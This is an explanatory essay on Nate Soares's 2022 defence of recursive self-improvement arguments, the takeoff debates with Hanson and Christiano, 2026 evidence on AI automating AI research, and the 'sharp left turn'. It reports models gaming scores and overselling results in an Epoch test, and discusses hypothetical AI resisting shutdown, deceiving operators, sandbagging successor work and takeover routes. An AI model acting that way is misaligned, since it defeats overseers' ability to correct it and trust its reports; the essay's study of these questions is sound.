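# Nate Soares on why MIRI talked about recursive self-improvement, and whether its case for AI risk needs it

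## What Soares argued, and the criticism he was answering

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the AI better at making the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Since about 2000, its most persistent advocates have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute.

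By the early 2020s, even people who shared MIRI's worries had begun to ask why it had spent so long on recursive self-improvement. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered them on the forum LessWrong on 12 June 2022. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* defends the old argument as correct and even cautious, but concedes that AI might do drastic things before it improves itself much. Soares wrote the outline, his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded it, and Soares edited the result, so the "I" of the post is Soares. He has since become better known as Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book claims that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building what they are trying to build.

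The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has a narrow sense and a broad one, and much of the quarrel comes from people switching between them. In the narrow sense, it means a seed AI, which is a small, well-understood AI built to rewrite its own design until it is a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly all kinds of thinking. In the broad sense, it means that AI does a growing share of AI research, whether or not any program rewrites its own code. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a similar contrast between a "hard" form, in which a model keeps its memories and goals while its architecture changes, and an "easy" form, in which one model trains its successor from scratch. One participant preferred to think of a continuum and offered the programming tool Claude Code as a partial case, since it writes most of the code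 used to improve it.

AI companies now use the term in its broad sense. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic as expecting its model Claude to find "compute multipliers" (ways to get more out of the same computing power) entirely by itself as the company approaches recursive self-improvement.

Ordinary human progress does not count as recursive self-improvement in either sense. LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive self-improvement* explains that people hand down knowledge and tools, but the brain that uses them stays the same. If the improver also got better, and quickly, the result would be an intelligence explosion, or "foom", which means very fast growth in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement. "Takeoff" is the more neutral word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above humans, at any speed and from any cause.

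### The complaint

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, debated Yudkowsky over several days in a text chat that MIRI later published. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writings relied too heavily on one "very powerful abstraction", optimisation repeatedly applied to itself, and neglected how such abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. He also thought AI would probably make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

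Yudkowsky admitted a different mistake. In arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would advance quickly, he had used the most powerful counter-argument he had. He missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier and for a more mundane reason, because people could make progress on a problem by using thousands of chips. He said that what he had written about self-improvement was still true, but that other things were also true and happened first.

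Ngo objected that applying an abstraction to the future requires an unspoken premise that nothing else will come along and make it less relevant. This premise, he said, "turns a correct argument about the wrong subject matter into an incorrect argument". Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that one should learn to state such premises out loud. Ngo wanted this concession because if one surprise had made self-improvement less important, another might do the same to the ideas behind Yudkowsky's current pessimism.

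Soares remembers critics putting the complaint more bluntly, asking why on earth Yudkowsky had spent so much time on self-improvement and whether this wasn't a sign of poor reasoning about AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can). He had heard it twice more in the month or so before he wrote, from people at OpenAI and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Critics also complained about MIRI's attention to orthogonality, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as getting resources. By 2022, all of these ideas looked so obvious to critics that dwelling on them seemed a sign of confusion.

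Soares's answer is mostly about MIRI's audience at the time. He writes that when he came to the field in 2013–14, common views were that AGI was impossible, that it could not exceed humans by much, or that it would automatically turn out good. MIRI argued against the mistakes people were then making. Soares has some sympathy with the view that it should have ignored them and written for savvier future readers, but he thinks it reasonable to write up the obvious reply when nearly everyone in a debate is saying obviously false things. He also suspects that the points look obvious today partly because somebody argued for them earlier. He doubts that everyone in machine learning has absorbed them even now, and gives the example of David Silver, the DeepMind researcher who led the work on AlphaGo.

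This is a fair defence of the choice of topic, but a weaker reply to Ngo's inference. A person can pick the right argument for the audience of 2008 and still have been too confident about which ideas would matter in 2021, and Yudkowsky had partly conceded this.

### The argument, premise by premise

Soares assumes that his readers know the argument and never sets it out in steps. Steve Newman, a sceptic, does so in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. Suppose people build an AI slightly better than they are at designing AI. It should then be able to design one better than itself, which can design a better one again. Taken apart, that rests on the following:

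1. Improving AI is a thinking task. It consists of mathematics, programming, and planning and reading experiments.
2. A capable enough AI can do that task at least as well as the people who do it now.
3. Returns do not run out near human level. Better designs remain to be found, and an AI that finds one is better placed to find the next.

So AI can end up far above humans.

Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible will reject the second premise. For everyone else, the argument depends mostly on the third. The usual support for it is that evolution built the human brain under tight limits on size and energy, and nothing indicates that the result is close to the maximum possible intelligence. This is a decent reason to expect that intelligence well above the human level is possible, but it doesn't show how long reaching that level would take.

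Yudkowsky has a simple model of recursive self-improvement. Let *k* be the number of new improvements that each improvement enables an AI to find and make. A first improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and after *n* rounds the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.5, the total never reaches 2 and the process fizzles. If *k* is 1.5, the tenth round alone adds about 58 improvements. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, objected in the comments under Soares's post that this model is too simple to be useful. He wrote that even very weak systems can have *k* above 1, and that the interesting question is always how long a system takes to make each kind of improvement, which the model leaves out.

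Another commenter objected that foom requires the returns on additional thinking to rise as AI gets smarter, and that nobody had established that they do. The objection applies to the word "rapidly" in Soares's conclusion that "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust". His three premises, if true, are enough to show that AI will reach those heights. Showing that it will do so rapidly takes a further premise about the time and resources each round of improvement requires, which the post does not supply.

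Soares calls the argument "conservative" in roughly the sense an engineer would. It describes one route that would be enough to take AI far past humans, without forecasting that AI will take that route first, or at all. If there turns out to be a quicker route, the claim about how far AI can go still holds. On this reading, the argument was meant to set a lower bound on how far AI could go, not to predict seed AI.

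### Kurzweil, Hanson and the low ceiling

The lower bound was meant to answer particular opponents. According to Soares, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) to continue indefinitely, even after AGI could contribute to AGI research. But if the pace of progress depends on the researchers, it would be strange for it to stay constant as they got faster and cleverer. Soares says that most people other than Kurzweil's followers ignored the topic, assumed that AGI "cannot fly all that high", or assumed that it could but that growth rates would stay much the same.

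Hanson was the most serious opponent. He and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog in 2008, and Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a reader, describes it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people building on each other's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", in which one project would pull away from the rest of the world.

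The underlying disagreement was about where human power comes from. Yudkowsky argued that a seemingly modest difference in design between chimpanzee and human brains had enormous consequences. Hanson thought the change had mattered once, by letting humans accumulate culture, and that culture had produced the gains since then. Soares summarizes Hanson's view as the claim that "the power is in the culture" and that superintelligences therefore could not outstrip the rest of humanity.

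Christiano thought this summary was unfair. He pointed out that Hanson agrees recursive self-improvement will happen, but expects it to be less local and slower than Yudkowsky does, and expects other strange things to come first. Hanson also doesn't appear to believe in a low ceiling for AI. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines a world of emulated human brains running on computers. As Christiano recalled, Hanson speculates there that within a few years of the first emulations, more alien AI systems will appear that can double their own productivity in a few weeks.

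Soares replied that the order of events is itself a test of the rival views, and that events so far do not look like Hanson's world as Soares understands it. He has a point about the order, since programs that learn from data arrived well before brain emulations. But the self-improvement argument was supposed to refute the claim that AI cannot far exceed humans, and wrongly predicting which technology comes first is a different mistake. In Hanson's case, at least, the argument did not quite address the disagreement.

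### What Go can and cannot show

Soares says the argument was sound and that events have since vindicated it, citing Go as his example. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi two months later. Soares names AlphaZero but gives the date as 2016. The error matters slightly because the 2016 program still relied on human culture, which only the later programs did without.

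Yudkowsky had argued in 2017, using AlphaGo Zero as his example, that you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like foom. The program used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and surpassed it in three days. A single laboratory built it with a fairly simple design, whereas Hanson had expected many components from a whole market of suppliers. And in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting.

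This is strong evidence against the belief that a long human tradition marks roughly the limit of what can be known about a subject, or that a machine would have to work up through that tradition. It also went against Yudkowsky's own expectations. He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. Soares quotes the more favorable half of this thought, that reality "held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between the two debaters. Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better than his opponent's, but the result still surprised him.

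The trouble with generalizing from Go is that it has fixed rules and a board that a computer can simulate perfectly with very little computation, and every game ends with an unambiguous result. A program can play millions of games and learn from each. Someone trying to design a drug or run a company has no such simulator and has to wait for real-world results. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that humans, too, had needed centuries to learn this closed game. That is true, and it shows how slowly humans learn, but it does not show that a machine can skip the wait when it needs facts from the outside world.

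The economics also differ. Christiano has argued that few people were competing to build Go programs, so a serious laboratory could leap ahead, which it could not do in a crowded industry.

Go also doesn't test recursive self-improvement itself. Some readers of Soares's post saw self-play as a modest instance of it, since a better player produces better games for the next version to learn from. Another replied that the program was improving only its training environment. DeepMind's researchers chose the network and the learning method. So Go supports the conclusion that AI can go far beyond people, in one narrow domain, but provides almost no evidence about the premises that were supposed to lead to that conclusion.

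### Was it only an argument?

Soares's history has a weak spot: MIRI was planning to build a self-improving seed AI, which is hard to explain if it talked about seed AI merely to show that AI could surpass humans. A reviewer raised this objection during LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, in a comment on Soares and Bensinger's post that calls their picture of the past somewhat inaccurate.

The reviewer's evidence is hard to dismiss. Around 2006, the Singularity Institute used its website to ask for money to begin a long-term project to create "recursively self-improving AI that displays true general cognition", which it called a Singularity seed. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called his employer the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He then said that he and his colleagues tended to picture a small team that has some deep insights, goes down to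 its basement, and after a while produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion.

Wei Dai (2025), an early participant in these debates, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's plan of around 2013 to build a world-altering "Friendly AI" was bad even given what people knew then. He quotes a line from the period according to which Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating such an AI. He remarks that what was common knowledge twelve years earlier now takes research to establish.

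Oliver Habryka disputes this account. He runs LessWrong and has spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he remembered a plan to make technical progress on alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend), build a public field around the problem, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. After the exchange, Wei Dai dropped the words "take over the world" from his description. Much of the dispute, though, concerns the years after 2013, and little in the thread supports Soares's account of the period around 2008.

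Soares acknowledges that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off, and denies only that this was the main reason MIRI talked so much about recursive self-improvement. He also says that he wasn't there. Yudkowsky, who was, had given a similar account to Ngo and his own readers the year before. He said that when an opponent gets stuck on a point and he has to argue it at length, people mistake that point for the centre of his beliefs. This explanation and one based on MIRI's own plans can both be true. Hanson's doubts explain why self-improvement took up so much of their debate, and MIRI's plans explain why Yudkowsky had thought about it so much beforehand. But a plan to build something is a bet on a particular route, so "conservative" describes it poorly. Soares's reading fits the logic of MIRI's argument better than it fits MIRI as an organisation.

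### The bet on understanding

Soares concedes more about deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. He calls it a fair criticism that MIRI's staff were slow to see how much it might achieve. He explains that in 2003 deep learning did not work and nothing else worked very well. It was reasonable to guess that progress would have to wait until somebody understood intelligence, and that this person could then build something small and clean and let it take over the hard work of improving itself. He adds in a footnote that this did not mean coding everything by hand. Yudkowsky's best guess was a system that would look small and well understood compared with the huge, opaque ones deep learning has since produced.

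People then created a lot of intelligence by comparatively brute force, without gaining much understanding of it. Soares thinks this was somewhat surprising under Yudkowsky's model. He credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with early, narrow predictions that proved correct. Soares says he himself still had "run-of-the-mill bad ideas about AI" as late as 2010.

Soares says MIRI began to take deep learning much more seriously in 2013. He recalled that at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 he was giving it a 10 to 40 per cent chance of going all the way to AGI, though he admits he was relying on memory seven years later. He and Yudkowsky then changed their minds after AlphaGo, more sharply than many around them, he believes, and he thinks his predictions since 2016 have held up well. In 2022 he still thought it fairly likely, but not certain, that AGI would come from something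 like deep learning.

The post does not make a claim that readers now associate with Soares, that an AI's capabilities will generalize (carry over to unfamiliar situations) further than its alignment does. He argued for that claim three days later, on 15 June 2022, in "A central AI alignment problem". LessWrong's users evidently thought the later post was more important, ranking it 42nd in the site's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* and the defence of recursive self-improvement 152nd.

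## Whether AI can become dangerous before it improves itself

Soares concedes that an AI might become dangerous before it can improve itself. Deep learning produces enormous, opaque systems, and an AI of that kind might find its own workings as baffling as its makers do. It might find other problems easier, and Soares and Bensinger give the example of nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules. A "kludgy" enough first AGI might learn enough about nanotechnology to kill everyone before it could "crack" itself. They still see a decent chance that the first AGI could get a big boost early on by improving its own design.

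Yudkowsky had said much the same in late 2021. He was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could be and still generalize, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine people scaling a system somewhat past human level without any self-improvement, with fast gains coming well before foom. He also thought it more plausible that AI would spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he wasn't sure this helped.

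Yudkowsky (2013) had earlier described the opposite order in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketching a takeoff in which an AI first rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware, and only then is smart enough to predict the structure of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without having improved itself. This supports Soares's view, since a step that Yudkowsky had placed after self-improvement came before it. But the molecular factories did not follow, which shows that an AI can achieve one step of a disaster scenario without making the rest easier.

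A human-level AI might also be dangerous just because it is easy to copy. One commenter under Soares's post pointed out that an AI that is copied or run faster is still human-level in an important sense. Many accounts of AI catastrophe need a system that does things people could not understand even with plenty of time, which a crowd of human-level workers may not be able to do. Another commenter replied that a team of copies, all wanting the same thing and all capable of graduate-level biology, would be frightening enough. The reply has some force, since a pathogen could kill many people without being beyond human understanding.

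Soares thinks a dangerous AI may be unable to improve itself, and the legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that it may be unwilling to. If people have reason to fear a smarter AI whose goals they can't control, then an AI has the same reason to fear a smarter successor, and that reason gets stronger the harder alignment is. The LessWrong user truepath raised the same puzzle and suggested two reasons an AI might still improve itself. It might find it much easier to extend its own abilities safely than to create a new kind of mind from scratch, or it might not care very much whether its later selves share its goals.

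Salib's argument works best against the old picture of a seed AI rewriting its own source code by itself. In an AI company, people decide to train the next model, and the current model helps because they tell it to. An AI that feared its successor would have to refuse the work or quietly do it badly. So the argument gives little reason to expect progress at these companies to slow, unless their models are already resisting them.

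### What *k* leaves out

Yudkowsky uses *k*, the number of new improvements that each improvement makes possible, to discuss how fast self-improvement would go if it started. The term comes from nuclear physics, where *k* is the number of neutrons that each neutron produces.

Suppose an AI starts with 10 improvements. If *k* is 0.8, those lead to 8 more, then 6.4, then 5.12, and the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 but never passes it. If *k* is 1.2, each round is larger than the last (10, 12, 14.4 and so on). Counting the original 10 as the first round, the total is about 260 after ten rounds and about 1,870 after twenty.

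Christiano objected that this arithmetic doesn't specify how long each round takes. The AI has its 260 improvements in a week and a half if a round takes a day, but it needs a decade if a round takes a year, which gives rivals and regulators time to react.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper treats time more carefully than the formula alone suggests. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because the reaction could not sustain itself without the neutrons that come out late, which are about 0.6 per cent of the total. For the "prompt" neutrons alone, which come out at once, *k* was 0.9946. If the prompt figure had been 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

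Yudkowsky therefore kept the name "intelligence explosion" for a prompt *k* well above 1, where an AI can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for a new chip factory. For a *k* only slightly above 1, he described a separate scenario, the "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributed roughly that view to Hanson. This answers Christiano in principle, but it leaves open which improvements to AI are prompt. An AI can rewrite a program in minutes, but training a large model to test an idea can take months, and building a chip factory takes years.

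A LessWrong user called DragonGod complained that nobody had shown rising returns to added intelligence. Strictly, growth doesn't need rising returns. If each round yields 1.2 times as much improvement as the last (a constant *k* of 1.2), growth is exponential as long as the rounds stay the same length. Foom also needs either a rising *k* or shorter and shorter rounds. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into five years. If experiments make every round take a year, the amount of improvement made each year grows by 20 per cent a year, which is impressive but gives people time to notice.

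Yudkowsky presented returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem, and his main evidence came from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not seem to be getting drastically harder to find. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. It also relies on evidence about natural selection, which may face different obstacles than an engineer would.

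DragonGod's second objection is harder to answer. More thinking may not bring increasing gains in power over the world, even if it brings increasing gains in the ability to think. In many fields, each further gain in the accuracy of predictions takes much more effort than the last. An AI could become far better at designing AI but only modestly better at forecasting an election.

### Gradual automation or a threshold

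Christiano doubted that *k* passing 1 would be a distinct event. In what he called the boring picture, improving AI is one job among many, and AI should become superhuman at it at about the same time as at other jobs, though the timing would vary a lot from job to job. He guessed that AI would surpass people at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, but he called the range made up. AI would take over some parts of that research while people still added value in others. Progress would speed up over years rather than decades, and firms would pick up each other's improvements as they do now.

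He contrasted this with the picture he saw behind MIRI's writing, in which AI improves the parts of its design it can, then gets stuck until a single innovation lets it improve rapidly without human help. Until that moment, the world looks much like today's. Christiano thought that tools for writing mediocre code, which were already speeding up ordinary engineers in 2022, were evidence for his own picture. He also thought the disagreement mattered in practice, because Soares's dismissal of prosaic alignment (work on aligning AI built with current methods) was strange if Soares gave even a 50 per cent chance to the boring world.

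Soares replied that he did not give it that chance, and that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for him (a point that would change his mind). He instead drew a comparison with evolution, in which natural selection, a dull process, pushed humans past some threshold, after which a different process drove the gains. He expected that similar shocks could happen again.

Soares thought the danger begins at whichever capability threshold comes first. That might be the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, the one at which a mind can improve itself, or, more realistically, one that nobody foresees. The self-improvement threshold could be the lowest in a small, clean design, but people were not building designs like that. His median guess was still that some self-modification would play a part. He also admitted that he, Yudkowsky or both had probably conflated the self-improvement threshold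 with the others, and he apologised for it.

This concession matters because once the argument no longer depends on *k*, the case for a sudden change has to rest on thresholds in general. Christiano asked whether anything supported such thresholds apart from the one example of chimpanzees and humans.

Bensinger replied that science has "click" moments, when many things fall into place at once. Starting a new field is a step from nothing to something, and one discovery often opens the way to the next. His main point was that people did not need to evolve a separate faculty for each science. People use the same brain for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, and all these fields appeared within a few decades or centuries of each other. An AI that could do one science would therefore probably have what it needed for the rest, and would cross many thresholds together. The combined effect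 might be enormous even if no single threshold mattered that much. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) opens with the same thought, and infers that AI capable of science would very quickly outperform people by a wide margin.

The history fits this argument less well than Bensinger suggests. People had modern brains for well over a hundred thousand years before they had chemistry. They lacked something else, plausibly writing, instruments and institutions, which is close to what Hanson had been saying. Bensinger could reasonably reply that an AI trained on human writing gets much of that at the start, and so would not have to wait. But that reply makes AI's rise depend more on culture than the comparison with chimpanzees implies.

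Christiano told one commenter that AI will speed up research slightly before it speeds it up radically. The commenter replied with a different reason to expect jumps, which was that particular abilities can appear abruptly even though the overall error of language models falls smoothly as they grow. In the commenter's example, the first model able to combine two distant fields in a coherent paper might have five good ideas rather than half of one.

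### What each side would measure

On Christiano's view, forecasters should plot how fast AI is improving, how much it speeds up researchers and how much value it produces elsewhere, and then extend the lines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since started building a tool for this. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty research tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

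Soares's view makes such lines less reassuring, since a smooth line is little evidence of what lies past the next threshold. His view is also harder to turn into a measurement. He said he found open-ended forecasts of the near future difficult, and preferred to be asked how a particular system would do on a particular task. Christiano complained that, as far as he could see, nothing would contradict Soares's model "until the end of days", which made it hard to find persuasive. Soares conceded that Christiano's model predicted each next small step more narrowly, and that he therefore lost a little credit every day that the step arrived, but he did not think the loss added up to much.

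Soares gave two examples that people can check. He said he would be surprised if tools like Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, improved smoothly until they could program projects as complex as Twitter with no human help. He also doubted that an AI could find a bug that depended on subtle behaviour of a whole large system before it was close to doing the "core" work of programming.

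### The predictions in late 2026

AI has improved smoothly so far. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. That is more than a thousandfold increase with no obvious break. Soares had thought that language models might stop improving any day, but they have not.

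It is less clear whether they have reached full automation. Twitter took teams of engineers years to build, and completing a 12-hour task half the time falls far short of that. The measure is also becoming less reliable. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it chose to score the runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Soares's condition for surprise is therefore half met, and the trend is toward meeting it fully.

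His remark about bugs is more awkward. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug and optimise their training systems. If some of those bugs are of the kind Soares meant, AI is already close to the core of programming by his own test. In that case, either AI is close to becoming dangerous or his test doesn't show where the danger begins.

Christiano expected AI to do AI research much as people do it, by writing programs and running experiments, but in a rather "dumb" way, trying many things and taking small steps. This prediction has done very well. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete in a "speedrun" to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days, closing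 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature.

Models do much worse when they have to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to devise a new training technique. Their results were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until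 chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also oversold their results in their write-ups.

Newer models that had probably read about the human method in training still failed to match it, so evidently carrying out an idea well was part of the difficulty, as was having one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar split in two case studies. In each, an agent took on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded its work. The agents did all the engineering unaided but fell short on the open-ended research. The weakness extends beyond invention. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own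 work.

The companies' accounts sound more dramatic than Epoch AI's results but are compatible with them. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in such work. Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, but that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not arrived. The small share of decisions that people make can include most of the important ones, and the models in Epoch AI's test could not produce major shifts in method.

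Christiano's economic prediction is harder to score because nobody has shown that AI has doubled the pace of AI research. He expected that by the time it did, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and probably about $1 trillion. OpenAI says the amount of text its models generate per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but that measures how much researchers use the models rather than how fast research advances. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google reports crossing at least one of them by late 2027 at about 30 per cent.

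The best experiment points the same way but answers a narrower question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one generation of models to another, but the study was a pilot on a single task with a clear score, the kind of work AI is already best at, and it did not compare people using AI with people working without it.

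The record so far mostly favours Christiano. He said in advance that AI would take over parts of research while people still mattered in others, and that is what the tests show. Soares can fit the same results into his own view by saying that invention is the threshold and AI has not crossed it yet. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test, which could help to show which view is right. If successive models reach a third of the human gain, then half, then most of it, AI research is going the way Christiano described. If they keep scoring low and then one suddenly does far better than the human method, that will be the threshold Soares described. But each round will need a new human invention that the models have not read about, and some inventions are harder to match than others, so a modest jump in the scores won't settle the question.

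## Why capabilities might generalize further than alignment

In "A central AI alignment problem", published three days after the defence of recursive self-improvement, Soares predicts that AI will at some point take a "sharp left turn". He expected readers to ask whether this was just self-improvement again, and answers in a footnote that he means something more like intelligence that is "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't. Self-improvement is one way to take the turn, he writes, and it could happen, but humans outstrip every other animal without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them.

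The sharp left turn is when an AI's capabilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. Soares guesses that some team will build an AI that works well enough outside its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. The AI probably won't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He guesses that its good behaviour will turn out, at the same moment, to have been shallow.

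### Why the two might come apart

Soares first argues that almost any demanding task rewards accurate beliefs and sensible plans, so many different kinds of training push an AI towards the same general skills. He compares this to arithmetic, which has a few simple laws that hold whatever people are counting. He calls the result an "attractor well", a hollow that differently trained systems all tend to roll into.

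An AI's skills don't determine what it uses them for. An AI that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to fill the universe with diamonds both need accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky explained in 2022 that beliefs and goals get different feedback. A false belief leads to failed predictions, and training corrects it. But a goal can fit every training case and still, in other situations, depart from what the makers wanted, so no failure shows up in training to be corrected.

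Greater ability then gives the AI more reason to abandon whatever good behaviour it has. Whatever it is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if nobody switches it off or changes its goals. A strong planner will notice this, though a weak one may never do so. A trained habit of accepting shutdown then gets in the way of the strong planner's plans, and Soares expects it to abandon the habit.

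The step about goals is the weakest. Facts about the world don't determine what an AI should want, but training can also influence its goals by rewarding good conduct. Soares attributes this objection to Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher. If the AI's makers could judge outcomes well, each correction would teach it a little about both how to achieve things and what to achieve. Soares replies that many of the gains in ability will come from somewhere other than training. Much of what people can do today comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and an AI could likewise build up knowledge that nobody trained into it. Ability and alignment can therefore grow together if the AI's abilities come from training that also rewards good conduct, but there is much less reason to expect this if the AI works most things out for itself.

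### Condoms and Minecraft

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more copies of their genes, but the apes never had that as a goal. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings both led to offspring. Humans can reason about genes, which those apes couldn't, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They even invented condoms, which let them have sex without having offspring. Soares points out that smart people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but have no wish to replace their love of good food with calculations about reproduction.

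He then imagines a laboratory called OpenMind. It trains AI systems in many video games and simulations, and has success getting them to pursue objectives described in plain English. It teaches them to let certain characters, who represent the operators, remove them from a game. It also trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

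Then one system takes the turn. OpenMind had trained it to accept shutdown and to stop persuading itself that bad situations were unlikely, but only the second lesson carries over. The system begins trying to avoid being switched off, and deceives its operators where that is useful. Wishful thinking gets in the way of almost any goal, so a more capable system has reason to keep avoiding it. Accepting shutdown also gets in the way of almost any goal, so the system has reason to resist it unless it actually wants its operators to be in charge. OpenMind could not tell from its tests whether the system wanted that or had only learned what to do in games.

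The example illustrates the claim but provides no evidence that the lesson about shutdown would fail. Soares relies on the general argument and on evolution to support that prediction.

### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Before humans, he argues, animals learned a great deal during their lives but lost it all when they died, while natural selection changed the next generation only slightly. Progress sped up enormously once people removed this bottleneck by passing on what they had learned. Language models learn from human writing from the start, so they don't have this bottleneck, and Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

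Pope also disputes the lesson about goals. He counts a person's own experiences, not their evolutionary history, as the training. On this view, people like ice cream because eating it rewarded them, so they turned out exactly as they were trained. An AI company that doesn't want a certain behaviour can avoid rewarding it.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that Pope's account of evolutionary history was misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Pope's conclusion far too sweeping. If explaining one event in detail made it useless as a comparison, people would have to discard most historical comparisons. Pope's advice about rewards also works best for behaviour that a company can foresee. Soares worries about options that an AI will have only later, just as ice cream did not exist when humans acquired their taste for sugar.

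In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to teach detailed lessons, and replaces evolution in the analogy with an imaginary engineer called Ev. She designs human drives on purpose, tests her humans in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and then leaves them alone. She has sensible reasons for giving them a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, and both work well in the test. When she returns in 2025, she finds Coca-Cola, video games, hormonal birth control, and people taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. She is surprised even though she had foresight, which natural selection lacks.

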